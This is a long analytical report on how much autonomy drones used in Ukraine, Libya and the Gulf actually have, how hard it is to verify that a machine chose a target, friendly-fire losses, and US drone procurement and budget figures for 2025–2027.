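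A drone can use a camera to correct drift in its estimated position. IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine’s Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* describes drones from KrattWorks that compare the ground below with stored satellite images. A lost drone can work out its position again by looking for a pattern such as a crossroads. The company says the drone can make "its own decisions, somewhat", about whether to return home or fly on through the jamming until the satellite signal comes back.

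At this stage a person still picks the target, and the drone controls only how it gets there. But the pilot needs the video feed to aim, and defenders have good reason to put jammers close to what they are protecting, so the link is most likely to fail in the last few hundred metres.

That is why engineers automated the final dive next. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* describes this on the Molniya, a Russian attack drone made of foam and plywood that reportedly cost about $300 at first. The pilot finds a target in the camera picture and locks on to it. Software tracks the target as a moving patch of contrast and steers the drone into it, so the attack continues even if jamming cuts the link after the lock.

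The weapon is still semi-autonomous because the pilot chose the target while looking at it, but without a link nobody can change that choice. According to CSIS, the tracker does not classify what it is following, so it cannot distinguish a tank from a tractor. If the target drives close behind another vehicle, the tracker could follow the wrong one, and the pilot could not correct it.

Choosing the target is the last task to move from the operator to the computer. The computer has to find objects in the camera image, identify which are targets, and pick one. This may require no new hardware, since a processor that can match landmarks in camera images can also run software that looks for vehicles.

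| Work done aboard | If jamming cuts the radio link | What a person still controls |
|---|---|---|
| Stabilisation and navigation | Drone follows its route or returns | Route and target, but aiming needs the link back |
| Holding a chosen target | Drone completes the attack | Choice of target; can call off the attack only while the link lasts |
| Choosing a target | Drone searches and attacks | Area, time and types of target, all set before launch |
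| Stabilisation only, with a fibre-optic cable | No effect, as commands travel by cable | Everything up to impact, unless the cable breaks |

Flight time shows the gap between the second and third rows. If a drone flying at 25 metres a second loses its link 500 metres from a target that the pilot has locked, it flies for 20 seconds after a person last looked. If it has to find its own target 60 km away, it flies for 40 minutes, and in that time the soldiers may leave and a bus may arrive.

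Target-holding has become common. CSIS reports that every mass-produced version of the Molniya has it as standard, and that Russia launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s in September 2025. Companies in Ukraine sell software for navigation, target recognition and the final approach that buyers can add to many types of drone, according to CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*.

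This seems to contradict Business Insider's *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI*, which cites a finding by the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, that neither side was yet fielding AI drones at scale. The sources probably differ on what counts as an AI drone. The institute's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* says that drones with machine learning still need an operator for tasks such as identifying a target. The Molniya fits that description, so the institute probably wouldn't count it as an AI drone, even if Russia launches many of them.

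Even target-holding is hard to confirm for a particular strike. ZALA Aero, which makes Russia's Lancet drone, has said that Lancets hit fast Ukrainian naval drones. One Lancet operator described an AI feature that "takes over and does the job" during the final approach. But Ukrainian specialists who studied footage of a strike on a naval drone told CSIS that the flight path looked more like a pilot's steering.

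### Fibre-optic cable

An army can keep human control of a drone despite jamming by having the drone trail a thin glass fibre back to its operator. Commands and pictures travel through the fibre as light, which radio jamming cannot affect. The operator sees the target until impact and can turn the drone away at any point before then.

The cable adds weight to the drone. CSIS notes that a long cable reduces the explosive a drone can carry and limits how long it can fly, whereas the Molniya's software gives comparable resistance to jamming without reducing range, payload or battery life. A commander who chooses the software over the cable therefore gains distance and explosive power but loses the pilot's ability to abort. The cable suits short flights near the front but would be of no use on a flight of a thousand kilometres.

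News reports sometimes confuse autonomous drones with drones steered through fibre-optic cables. UNIAN, a Ukrainian news agency, reports complaints from Russian soldiers about Ukraine's new "autonomous" drones, which it says use AI and are steered through such cables. These drones may well have software to help the pilot, but the cable is there so that a person can keep flying them.

### What would show that a machine chose

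To establish that a machine chose a target, an investigator would need to know what the drone's software detected and what commands the pilot sent. The wreck may hold the software's record if the storage survives, but the record of the pilot's commands stays with the army that made the attack. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) points out that a drone flying without a data link may leave no operator logs or video feed. Evidence is therefore likely to be scarcest for the attacks with the least human control.

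Video evidence is also biased towards drones that kept their video link. Footage from a drone's camera normally reaches the public only if the drone transmitted it, so footage that runs up to the moment of impact comes from a drone that was still in contact. A strike by a drone that had lost contact would appear only if another drone filmed it. A working video feed also does not prove that someone was steering, because commands and video often use different frequencies and jamming can block one without the other.

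### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that dives on its target and explodes. In a report on breaches of the arms embargo, the UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021) described fighting in 2020 between the Turkish-backed government in Tripoli and the forces of Khalifa Haftar. News outlets around the world then ran headlines saying that a drone had attacked people without human control.

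The panel's report is more ambiguous. It states that convoys and retreating soldiers had been "hunted down and remotely engaged" by uncrewed combat aircraft "or" by lethal autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2 and other loitering munitions. The "or" leaves unclear which of them made any given attack, and "remotely engaged" fits a remotely piloted aircraft at least as well as an autonomous one. In the next sentence, which is more important, the panel wrote that operators had programmed the autonomous weapons to attack without needing a data connection, and called this a true "fire, forget and find" capability. "Find" suggests that the drones could search for targets, but the sentence describes an ability and gives no date, place or victim for any attack that used it.

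Readers also disagree about the source. Aviation Week reported that a footnote attributed the claim to a single confidential source. The footnote reads "Confidential source", but it comes at the end of the paragraph, after a sentence about Turkish equipment jamming Haftar's drones, so it could cover the whole paragraph or only the jamming. Either way, an outsider cannot check the source.

It is also unclear whether a Kargu-2 killed anyone. An article from The Verge, which the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) reproduces in its online casebook, noted that the panel never says outright that one did. The article quoted the panel as saying that Haftar's forces "suffered significant casualties", but in the panel's text those words follow a sentence about Haftar's Pantsir air defence vehicles and seem to refer to the vehicles.

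The manufacturer, STM, denied the story. Its chief executive said the drone attacks only after "a manual operator pressing a button" and that the operator can cancel at any time before the strike, according to EurAsian Times. However, Aviation Week found that STM's website described an autonomous mode in which the drone uses AI to identify a target. The claim that the operator can always cancel also conflicts with the panel's account, because cancelling requires a working link.

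A Turkish official, quoted in TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*, added that Turkey's armed forces have a clear procedure for giving the final order. But according to Aviation Week, forces of the Tripoli government operated the drone, and they may not have followed Turkish procedure.

The panel's main concern was the Kargu-2's presence in Libya, and it had much better grounds for that claim. Its table of embargo breaches lists Turkey as responsible for the transfer. The table also includes an Israeli Harpy, which its maker openly calls autonomous. Both entries show that the weapons reached Libya, but not which mode anyone used them in.

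### Russia's V2U

The evidence is better for the V2U, a propeller-driven Russian attack drone with a warhead of about 3 kg. Ukraine's military intelligence directorate (HUR) published a description of it on 9 June 2025. Hubina (2025), in *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*, quotes the description's main claim, that the V2U can "autonomously search for and select targets using artificial intelligence".

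HUR had captured drones to examine, but it is at war with Russia, which built them, and the parts it published do not prove the claim. They include a good camera, a drive for storing images and an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer that can run AI models in flight. The same parts would suit a drone that only matched landmarks. Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* says the drone could find and attack targets by itself if its models were well trained, and that there is "likely a lot of nuance". HUR has also found a Jetson computer in an upgraded Shahed, a larger one-way attack drone. UNITED24 Media's *Russia Deploys Upgraded Shahed Drones With Nvidia AI and Western Tech* says only that people believe the computer enables target recognition.

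Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) reports that the V2U carried a router for LTE, the 4G mobile phone standard, with a SIM card from a Ukrainian provider. A pilot could use the router to fly the drone by camera. According to CSIS, drones that Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 still had LTE modems, but those from October and November had no modem or other external communication system.

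Nobody can have steered those later drones in flight. They might have flown to a fixed point loaded before launch, as a cruise missile does, in which case a person chose the target. CSIS thinks they did more than that, because their onboard software reportedly includes YOLOv5, a widely used program that locates and labels objects in images. It concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous weapon in combat. Repeated hits by drones without modems on vehicles that had moved since launch would be stronger evidence.

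The most cited incident is weaker evidence because it happened in May 2025, before any of the drones without modems were found. Serhii Beskrestnov, the Ukrainian specialist who reported the Switchblade loss, described seven V2Us over the village of Velykyi Burluk in the Kharkiv region. He said they detected vehicles near a parcel depot and people at a market, formed a circle, and dived. CSIS treats this as independent target selection by the group of drones.

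Long War Journal, which is more careful, offers two explanations, assuming that the drones chose their own targets and that the targets were civilian. The software may have been unable to tell civilian vehicles from military ones, or its programmers may have set it to attack civilian vehicles because soldiers on both sides use them. A third possibility is that a Russian pilot watched the market on a screen and chose it, if these V2Us had modems like those found in June and July. The damage to the vehicles would be the same in all three cases, so it can't show which explanation is right.

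How the V2U drones coordinate is also partly guesswork. They flew in groups of up to six or seven, with different colours painted on their wings. Beskrestnov thinks they used these colours to recognise one another. CSIS says this is consistent with their behaviour but cannot confirm it, while Long War Journal presumes that they could communicate by LTE or Wi-Fi. Flying in formation would not show whether a person or the drone chose the target.

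### Ten quadcopters near Chasiv Yar

In June 2026 a Ukrainian drone developer, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, said that his country had tested drones that killed people without a human making the decision. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), summarising a New Scientist article, says that about two years earlier ten quadcopters flew towards the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and that two Russian soldiers died. A later Small Wars Journal article places the test near Chasiv Yar, just west of Bakhmut, and says that the drones cut their own communications after someone switched them to "Terminator mode".

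This claim is more specific than the UN panel's, because it gives an approximate place and date, a number of drones and a number of deaths, and it comes from a named person in the industry. But he is the only source, so *Line Crossed?* goes too far in saying he "confirmed" the killings. The Ukrainian government has not confirmed the test, and officially Ukraine does not field weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement.

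Kokhanovskyy also has an interest in being believed, because he develops drones and thinks Ukraine should relax its rules against autonomous targeting. His story may still be true, since someone trying to make such weapons acceptable could have described a milder instruction than to destroy everything. But drones that had cut their links could not have sent back pictures of the two soldiers, so someone must have learned of the deaths another way, perhaps from a drone watching overhead, whose video would be much stronger evidence than interviews.

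### Operation Spiderweb

On 1 June 2025 the Security Service of Ukraine (SBU) attacked Russian bombers on their airfields with small first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers by watching video from the drone's camera. Agents had hidden the drones in wooden cabins on lorries and left Russia before hired drivers took the lorries towards the bases. The cabin roofs opened by remote control, and the drones flew the short distance to the runways. Janes' *Operation Spiderweb* (2025) puts the number of drones at 117, based on official Ukrainian statements.

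Most of the pilots were far from the targets. Security Service of Ukraine's *‘Spider Web’ is the result of a unique symbiosis* says that the service's best drone operators gathered at a control point for the attack. CEPA's *Ukraine Attack the Spider’s Web Still Needs Humans* explains that they flew the drones from Ukraine through Russia's mobile phone network, which hid the control signals among ordinary traffic. Planners had marked the weakest parts of each type of target aircraft, such as the fuel tanks and wing roots.

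The drones in Operation Spider's Web used ArduPilot, a free autopilot program popular with hobbyists, which can follow a planned route. Chatham House's *Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025) says that the software let drones continue when pilots briefly lost the signal. The Security Service of Ukraine's *SSU releases unique footage of special operation ‘Spider Web’* states that some drones lost their signal and switched to a planned route "using AI", and that the warhead went off automatically on contact with a specific target.

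A drone can follow a planned route, and a fuse can fire on contact, without AI in any demanding sense. It is unclear whether any drone recognised an aircraft and aimed at it without a pilot. Ukraine reportedly trained software on old Russian aircraft in museums, which would make sense only if the software had to recognise something. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web Shows Future Drone Warfare* describes such programs as simple algorithms trained on very specific data. CEPA thinks machine vision may have helped in the final phase but finds "no direct evidence" for it.

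Analysts have drawn opposite conclusions from the footage. Winberg, in *We Have the Technology*, saw planned routes and pilots steering drones on to valuable aircraft, and Janes also thinks that operators probably took manual control at the end. Grey Dynamics, in *Operation Spiderweb*, judged that the drones' movements looked more like the result of a machine's decisions, partly because operators were unlikely to be near enough to fly such short-range drones. Control through the phone network removes that objection, so the case that pilots were in control is stronger.

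But the drones that lost contact were the least likely to send back footage, so the videos are not enough to establish what happened to them. Both accounts may be correct if the SBU's applies to some drones that are not in the videos and Winberg's applies to all those that are.

Even the most automated version would have left people with a good deal of control. They had picked the airfields and aircraft types over 18 months of planning, and a parked bomber is large, distinctive and unlikely to move. If a drone lost its signal and hit the bomber its pilot had been approaching, a person had selected that target. If it found that bomber already burning and chose the next one, whether a person had selected the target depends on whether the bombers on one airfield are a "specific target group". The airfield attack is a far easier case than a drone looking for vehicles near a market.

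The SBU claimed that the attack hit 41 aircraft and left most of them beyond repair. Janes compared videos with satellite images from before and after the attack and found 12 aircraft destroyed, two damaged and eight possibly damaged. The total is 22 at most, although some damage may not be visible from space. This discrepancy is a reason to check the SBU's other statements too, but outsiders have no comparable way to count the drones that finished the attack without a pilot.

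### Interceptor drones

Both sides also use small drones to ram other drones in the air or explode beside them. Usually, radar or a monitoring network finds the target, an autopilot keeps the interceptor steady, and a pilot steers it by camera. The pilot decides whether the object is hostile and whether to hit it, although a person or machine may already have labelled it, as with the Switchblade.

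Beskrestnov says in 112.ua's *Why Ukraine's Anti-Drone Systems Sometimes Target Their Own UAVs* that pilots often hesitate to attack an aircraft they don't recognise, for fear that it is an expensive one of their own. This delay may let an attacker through. Long War Journal reports that Russia has begun training the V2U to dodge interceptors.

Developers are trying to automate more of the pilot's work. Kokhanovskyy is building a battery of 64 interceptors that would need a person only at the last step. If that step is approving each attack, and one person takes five seconds per approval, the last of 64 simultaneous requests would take more than five minutes to approve. A target flying at 50 metres a second would cover 16 km in that time. To avoid this delay, the battery would have to use many operators, let an operator approve targets in groups, or attack without approval.

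No independent success rate for interceptors appears to be public, and a single figure could mean several things. If 100 attack drones cross the front and crews send 80 interceptors against 50 of them, downing 40, the success rate is 50% per interceptor, 80% per drone engaged, or 40% of the whole attack. A manufacturer could truthfully quote the 80%. All three figures leave out friendly drones that the interceptors hit by mistake, and none measures whether the software or the pilot was responsible for the success.

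### Missiles and drones together in the Gulf

During Iran's attacks in 2026, defenders faced ballistic missiles and slow drones in the same period, which front-line interceptor crews mostly do not. In the earlier timing examples, a crew had 10 seconds to decide about a ballistic missile and 46 seconds to decide about a drone. A crew that spent 20 seconds checking a drone would miss its chance to decide about a missile that appeared at the same moment.

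Operators could leave missiles to the automatic mode and save their attention for drones and aircraft, but only if the computer classifies each track correctly. The Patriot classified the Tornado as a missile in 2003, so this approach would have left the aircraft to the automatic mode.

A more automatic battery would probably not have prevented the strike on the port in Kuwait, because the drone reportedly escaped detection. It would probably not have prevented the loss of the three F-15Es either, because a fighter pilot probably fired at them. But a crew expecting missiles as well as drones has less time to check each radar track, when allied fighters are also likely to be in the air.

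AI was also used in the Iran war, mostly for tasks other than firing weapons. According to Just Security's essay, it automated or advised on steps before and after firing. The later Small Wars Journal article describes American practice as one in which AI helps find and rank targets while a person makes the final decision.

### Drones lost to their own side

Soldiers at the front in Ukraine do not always try to identify a drone before they act. UNIAN, relaying interviews by Business Insider, quotes Mykyta Rozhkov of the drone and weapons maker Frontline Robotics, who calls friendly fire and friendly jamming one of the main causes of equipment losses there. A drone flying at 25 metres a second covers 100 metres in four seconds, and Rozhkov says that if something that looks like a drone is flying at you from less than that distance, it may be better to shoot it down.

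Nobody has published a total, so Rozhkov's phrase "one of the main causes" is an impression. His company sells drones and could benefit from replacing destroyed ones, although firms told Business Insider that they expected little extra business from this because Ukraine's defence budget is exhausted. Soldiers' accounts support what he says about the cause but don't show how many drones are lost this way. Some said they jam everything in a panic, and some said they sometimes bring down a friendly drone on purpose to be safe.

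Jamming differs from shooting because a crew cannot block an enemy drone and spare a friendly one on the same channel, even if they know which is theirs. Dimko Zhluktenko, an operator in Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, told Baker in *Ukraine’s electronic warfare fight against Russian drones is so chaotic* that many Ukrainian drones use the same frequencies as Russian ones. Russia's Zala and Ukraine's Shark, both reconnaissance aircraft, are an example. Better identification would only help a jamming crew decide when to switch off.

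This gives Ukrainian engineers a second reason to move functions onto the drone itself, since a drone that can finish its flight despite Russian jamming can also survive Ukrainian jamming. However, Ukrainian forces can then no longer stop the drone by jamming it.

Jamming does not affect fibre-optic drones, but soldiers can still disable them by cutting their cables. Troops told Business Insider that they cut cables they find with scissors, knives or bare hands, without always knowing whose they are. One said that everyone in his unit carries scissors for this. Ground robots seem to have less trouble with friendly troops. DevDroid, which makes them, acknowledges some friendly-fire mistakes but does not think that soldiers shoot at its machines deliberately.

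UNITED24 Media's *Russian Forces Shoot Down Own Drones, Then Claim Them as Trophies*, citing The Moscow Times, reports that Russian mobile fire groups also often aren't told about friendly flight paths, shoot down their own side's drones, and then present the wreckage as Ukrainian to collect a reward. UNITED24 is a Ukrainian state outlet with a motive to publicise Russian failures, but the incentive to make such false claims is plausible in any army that pays for kills. Each false claim would remove a friendly loss from the records and add an enemy one.

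Honest units will undercount too. When a drone's picture freezes in a jammed area, its pilot may be unable to tell whose jammer caused it and may reasonably blame the enemy. Developers mainly see the flights that pilots recorded. If a drone lost its link and then chose the wrong target, its own side could report only that it did not come back.

### Delta and the drones it cannot follow

UNIAN reports that drone operators sometimes message neighbouring units to agree on a time and direction for safe passage, but the message reaches only the units the operator thinks to contact.

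Ukraine's battle-management system, Delta, can spread the information much more widely. It is an online map of the fighting that shows known Russian targets, helps units coordinate, and has a layer for tracking and managing Ukrainian drones. A crew about to fire or switch on a jammer could check the map first. UNIAN says the layer may reduce friendly fire, which is plausible, but there are no published figures for losses before and after its introduction.

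Delta's usefulness for tracking drones depends on how recent the positions are. A drone flying at 25 metres a second moves 1.5 km in a minute, so when many drones are in the air, a minute-old mark on the map could belong to any of several. A drone cannot report its position over a link it has lost, or if it was built without a modem. For such drones, Delta could show at most a planned route or an estimate, and if the drone chooses its own target, even its operator does not know where it will go.

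## What governments are buying

Ukraine and Russia build many millions of first-person-view drones a year from cheap Chinese parts, according to Roblin's *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* (2026). The US military also wants small attack drones in bulk, but American law bars it from using those parts. The Pentagon's main programme aims to acquire more than 200,000 drones by 2027. Even at a combined two million a year, Ukraine and Russia would build 200,000 in little more than five weeks.

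Roblin estimates factory output, whereas many American figures describe an earlier stage. The Pentagon requests money, Congress appropriates it, officials sign contracts, companies deliver, and inspectors accept or reject what arrives. The number of drones has tended to shrink at each step, so a headline about a request can overstate how many soldiers have.

### Replicator

Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, launched Replicator in August 2023 to field thousands of unmanned systems within two years. According to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026), the plan was meant to offset China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and troops with cheap drones, which would spread American firepower over many machines and make an enemy spend expensive interceptors on them. The drones were to be "attritable", meaning cheap enough that commanders could tolerate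 losing them.

Several current and former officials told DefenseScoop (2025) that troops had received hundreds of drones by the August 2025 deadline. The exact number is classified (The Washington Times, 2025). Officials had been much more optimistic in public. Hicks described production as on track in 2024, and Hegseth told Congress in June 2025 of "enormous strides" towards fielding thousands (Responsible Statecraft). They may have been thinking of contracts, because MeriTalk reports that the Pentagon had thousands more drones on order.

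Little is public about Replicator's total cost. The Pentagon asked to move $300 million into the programme from its fiscal 2023 budget, secured $200 million for 2024 and requested $500 million for 2025. This money also had to cover software and drones still on order, so dividing it by the hundreds of drones delivered would not give a meaningful unit price.

The Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress ask whether Replicator complied with Directive 3000.09, how many people would be needed to operate thousands of drones, and what training those operators would need. Some members of Congress said they had difficulty getting information about the programme. The Pentagon, citing operational security, named only some of the drones it had chosen.

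Replicator's supporters say it succeeded in a broader aim, changing how the Pentagon buys new technology. That may be true, but it is much harder to check than a count of drones. In late 2025 the Pentagon dissolved Replicator into a new office, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, according to a commentary in Defense One (2026). Replicator's counter-drone work had already gone to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which leads the Pentagon's efforts against small drones.

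### The Drone Dominance Program

In July 2025 Hegseth issued a memo telling the military to equip its troops with American-made drones. The memo also cancelled policies that had limited production and access, ExecutiveGov reports. The Drone Dominance Program followed that December. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Plans Order for 60K More Drones as Drone Dominance Competition Expands* describes a two-year, $1.1 billion program with four competitive phases about six months apart. Orders are supposed to grow from 30,000 drones in the first phase to 150,000 in a later one, and the target price per drone is supposed to fall from $5,000 to about $3,000.

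Sources disagree on the total number of drones. MeriTalk gives more than 200,000, and ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon Eyes $50B to Scale Autonomous Weapons Production* gives about 340,000. If the whole $1.1 billion were spent on drones, each would cost $5,500 at the smaller total and about $3,200 at the larger. The lower price is closer to the target prices, but buying about 340,000 drones would require the later phases to go very well.

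Each phase centres on a trial called a Gauntlet, in which military operators fly the competing companies' drones through set missions. The highest-ranked companies then receive orders. Skycutter's Shrike 10 Fiber, a Ukrainian design that trails up to 20 km of fibre-optic cable, won the first Gauntlet, at Fort Benning in Georgia. It scored 99.3 out of 100, against 87.5 for the runner-up, according to Tech Times' *Pentagon FPV Attack Drone Orders Hit 20,000, Trail 30,000 Target* (2026). Tech Times credits the cable, because drones with radio links lost control under jamming. This is plausible, though Travis Metz, who managed the programme, told senators that the ranking was only a snapshot of how the invited companies had performed on these missions.

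The result is encouraging for human control, because the cable keeps a pilot in charge until impact. It also shows that the Pentagon's contest rules did not favour removing the pilot. The operators had only two hours' training on each system, which may have helped designs that are easy to fly.

Deliveries have been slow. The programme publishes its orders on a website, which Tech Times and Roblin checked 11 weeks apart.

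| First-phase drones | 7 June 2026 | 25 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered | 20,000 | 22,320 |
| Delivered or shipped | About 2,960 | 13,440 |
| Companies that had completed their orders | 1 | 3 |

The Pentagon has said throughout that it ordered 30,000 drones. Tech Times attributes the shortfall to one winner, Napatree, which had not yet received a contract. But Roblin reports that the first contracts were for 1,500 to 3,000 drones each, so one missing contract could not explain a gap of 10,000.

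The companies were supposed to deliver everything within four and a half months. More than five months after the competition, they had delivered 60% of the drones on the website, or 45% of the 30,000. Roblin blames a shortage of motors, batteries, chips and other parts from outside China. The programme's managers expected some shortage and hoped large orders would persuade American firms to make the parts.

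Some delivered drones may not be ready for use either. The website listed every drone delivered by Skycutter and two other companies as pending inspection. Inspectors may have found faulty or forbidden parts, or may have been behind with the paperwork. As of late August, the Pentagon had not formally accepted any of the cable-guided drones that had won its competition.

### The second Gauntlet

Forty-nine companies brought 79 designs to a qualifying round in June, and 19 companies flew 23 designs in the main trial at Fort Carson, Colorado. ExecutiveGov's *Drone Dominance Program Selects Top 5 for 60,000-Drone Order* says the core test was whether a drone could "find, fix and finish" a target at close quarters or from 15 km away. Operators repeated part of each run after dark. In separate lanes, the drones faced electronic warfare and other counter-drone systems.

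All 11 designs that flew the long-distance test reached 15 km, whereas only 24% of drones in the first Gauntlet had reached 10 km (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*). That is a large improvement in six months, even allowing for some changes in competitors. The Pentagon now plans to buy about 60,000 drones from the leading companies and will set each company's share when it awards the contracts. Defense Daily's *Defense Watch* reports that Vector, which finished fourth in one category, will build 5,000.

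Officials say these drones are cheaper than the first batch. Tech Times had reported that orders in the second round were worth at least $300 million. Spread over 60,000 drones, that would be $5,000 each, the same as the programme's starting price. The final contracts may well be for less.

Operators flew 1,858 sorties, an average of 81 for each design. This is a serious trial by the standards of cheap drones, but a small sample for measuring rare mistakes. A design that made no identification errors in 81 independent sorties could still have an error rate of up to 3.6%, at the 95% confidence level. The headline results cover range and ranking, not how often a pilot or a drone chose the wrong target.

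The programme's most ambitious orders are still to come. Harper reports that a smaller contest for "bomber" drones was due in October 2026, and that the third and fourth Gauntlets would follow the second at intervals of about six months. That would put the fourth in the second half of 2027. If the companies delivered those drones no faster than the first batch, many would arrive in 2028, after the Pentagon's target date.

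### A request for $54.6 billion

The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which took over Replicator, received $225.9 million in fiscal 2026. For fiscal 2027 the Trump administration requested $54.6 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026), which describes the group as a little-known office that tests systems with American commandos. DefenseScoop, citing a budget document, reported an increase of more than 24,000%.

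Part of that increase comes from a change in bookkeeping. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the request brings together spending on "all unmanned efforts", including training and maintenance, under one office for the first time. The official gave the total as $53.6 billion. The larger figure seems to combine two kinds of funding, so the extra $1 billion is probably money requested through the ordinary budget.

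ExecutiveGov divides the $53.6 billion into five parts:

| Purpose | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Buying unmanned systems | 16.9 |
| Counter-drone systems | 14.4 |
| Logistics in contested areas | 13.5 |
| Collaborative autonomy | 4.5 |
| Institutional systems and personnel | 4.3 |

(ExecutiveGov calls all of this the Drone Dominance Program, and other sources call it the Drone Dominance initiative. The programme with the Gauntlets costs $1.1 billion, about a fiftieth as much.)

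Collaborative autonomy, which presumably includes software for drones that work together, accounts for 8% of the request. Spending is a poor measure of how much the software does, because a program costs almost nothing to copy to another drone. None of the five headings mentions identifying friendly craft. The Pentagon may have included this under one of them, such as counter-drone systems, but the published breakdown does not show how much money would go to this work.

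Nearly all the money requested for Golden Dome and the wider drone initiative depended on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass some budget measures by a simple majority. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026), the Pentagon asked for $350 billion through reconciliation and another $1.1 trillion through the annual appropriations process.

The appropriations committees of both houses disliked this plan. The House committee called it "risky and uncoordinated", according to MeriTalk's *House Panel Advances $1.1T FY 2027 Defense Spending Bill*. In its *Explanatory Statement*, the Senate Appropriations Committee noted that almost a year after Congress passed an earlier round of reconciliation money, the Pentagon had committed only half of it. It added that stopgap budgets do not extend programmes funded through reconciliation.

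| Fiscal 2027 | Requested in total | House committee's bill | Senate committee's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Autonomous Warfare Group | $54.6 billion | $1 billion | $3 billion in additional funds |
| Golden Dome | About $17.5 billion | $0.4 billion | $9.4 billion |

The Senate figures come from the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*. The same bill has an additional $2 billion for Task Force 401, and the House bill has $1.4 billion. Even the Senate's $3 billion for the autonomous warfare group is about a twentieth of the request, but it is 13 times what the group received the year before.

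None of this is law. In late November 2026, Defense Daily reported that a stopgap budget would expire on 11 December and that the reconciliation bill looked close to failing, with Democrats due to take control of both chambers in January. According to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026), the risk of a stopgap lasting the whole year is growing. If such a stopgap extended the previous year's funding unchanged, the autonomous warfare group would get roughly $226 million.

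Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said it would consider giving up some expensive conventional weapons to free up money to keep buying drones, ExecutiveGov reports. Hegseth describes the reconciliation money as a one-time investment that would take the Pentagon from thousands of autonomous systems to hundreds of thousands, and eventually millions.

A single large payment suits buying hardware much better than maintaining human control. Stored drones may last several years, but crews leave and their replacements need training. Test ranges and people to keep friendly flight plans up to date also cost money every year. If Congress funded the drones once and crew training fell behind, the military could end up with more weapons for each competent operator.

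### Golden Dome

The Senate committee's bill would give the Golden Dome missile shield less money than the administration wanted, but the funding would depend less on reconciliation. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* reports that the administration had asked for only about $400 million of the programme's money in the ordinary budget. The committee offered $9.4 billion there. News reports concentrated on what the bill left out, and Lawrence (2026), in *Appropriators slash Trump’s $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill*, compares it with the full request.

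The budget also affects how much time operators have to decide, because giving them even 30 seconds requires many more interceptors in orbit. General Guetlein plans to let operators choose how much automation to use. Congress could prevent this without debating it, by funding only enough interceptors for a system that fires without delay.

For defences nearer the ground, the Senate bill provides $32 billion for interceptors and adds $170 million for software to develop and connect air and missile defences. The software money could help fix the poor links between units that contributed to several friendly-fire cases. The same connections could also let a computer pass targets between batteries faster than their crews could check them.

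The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026) relays a report that SpaceX received contracts worth $4.16 billion for satellites to track aircraft and $2.29 billion for a space data network. In the committee's view, neither contract involved meaningful competition, and it wants several suppliers for that reason. Having several could also help with identification, because crews who depend on different suppliers' equipment are less likely to share the same false track.

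### Deliveries to the Middle East

In 2026 the Pentagon's new office for unmanned systems delivered over 1,300 one-way attack drones, 100 unmanned boats and underwater craft, and 24,000 counter-drone systems to Central Command, which oversees American forces in the Middle East, according to ExecutiveGov's *DRPM-UxS Fielded $782M in Drones, Counter-UAS to CENTCOM* (2026). The effort cost $782 million. The count of 24,000 is hard to interpret because "system" could mean a radar with launchers or one small interceptor.

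The US Army has delivered nearly 1,500 small drones called Launched Effects to 11 divisions and three task forces, Defense Daily reports. In September, Task Force 401 signed ten counter-drone contracts with a combined ceiling of $4.15 billion. The ceiling limits how much it can order under the contracts but does not commit it to spending that much.

Sending attack drones and counter-drone weapons to the same region also creates more opportunities for friendly fire. If an area has ten times as many of each, there are a hundred times as many possible encounters between a friendly drone and a friendly weapon. Most encounters will be harmless, and crews may get better at identifying each other's drones. But an identification method that works for a few drones, such as phoning the neighbouring unit, may not work for hundreds.

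### Approving counter-drone weapons faster

Before a unit can use a counter-drone system, lawyers must review the weapon, safety officials must assess its hazards, and other offices must approve its radio frequencies and connections to military networks. On 28 September 2026 Hegseth signed a memo to shorten this process. According to ExecutiveGov's summary, the memo leaves the rules on operational use unchanged, so it does not loosen the limits on what a unit may shoot at.

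Lawyers should now finish a review of a counter-drone weapon within ten days of receiving the information they need. Non-weapon equipment, such as a passive sensor, will not need an extensive review. The armed services may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates a new risk. Officials also have to rely on tests and approvals from other parts of the government where they apply. If tests suggest that the risk is low or manageable, officials can give a temporary approval while the paperwork continues.

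The memo also requires commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system. Anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation, which goes to Task Force 401. If an official does not answer within 30 days, the requester must notify Hegseth's front office.

Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports that the corrected copy, dated 5 November, still requires officials to record any delay or refusal as a "risk of inaction". Under the corrections, a deputy general counsel for unmanned-systems programmes no longer has a role in coordinating legal support and helping with a "fielding review". Officials now send completed legal reviews to the Pentagon's general counsel through Task Force 401's own legal adviser.

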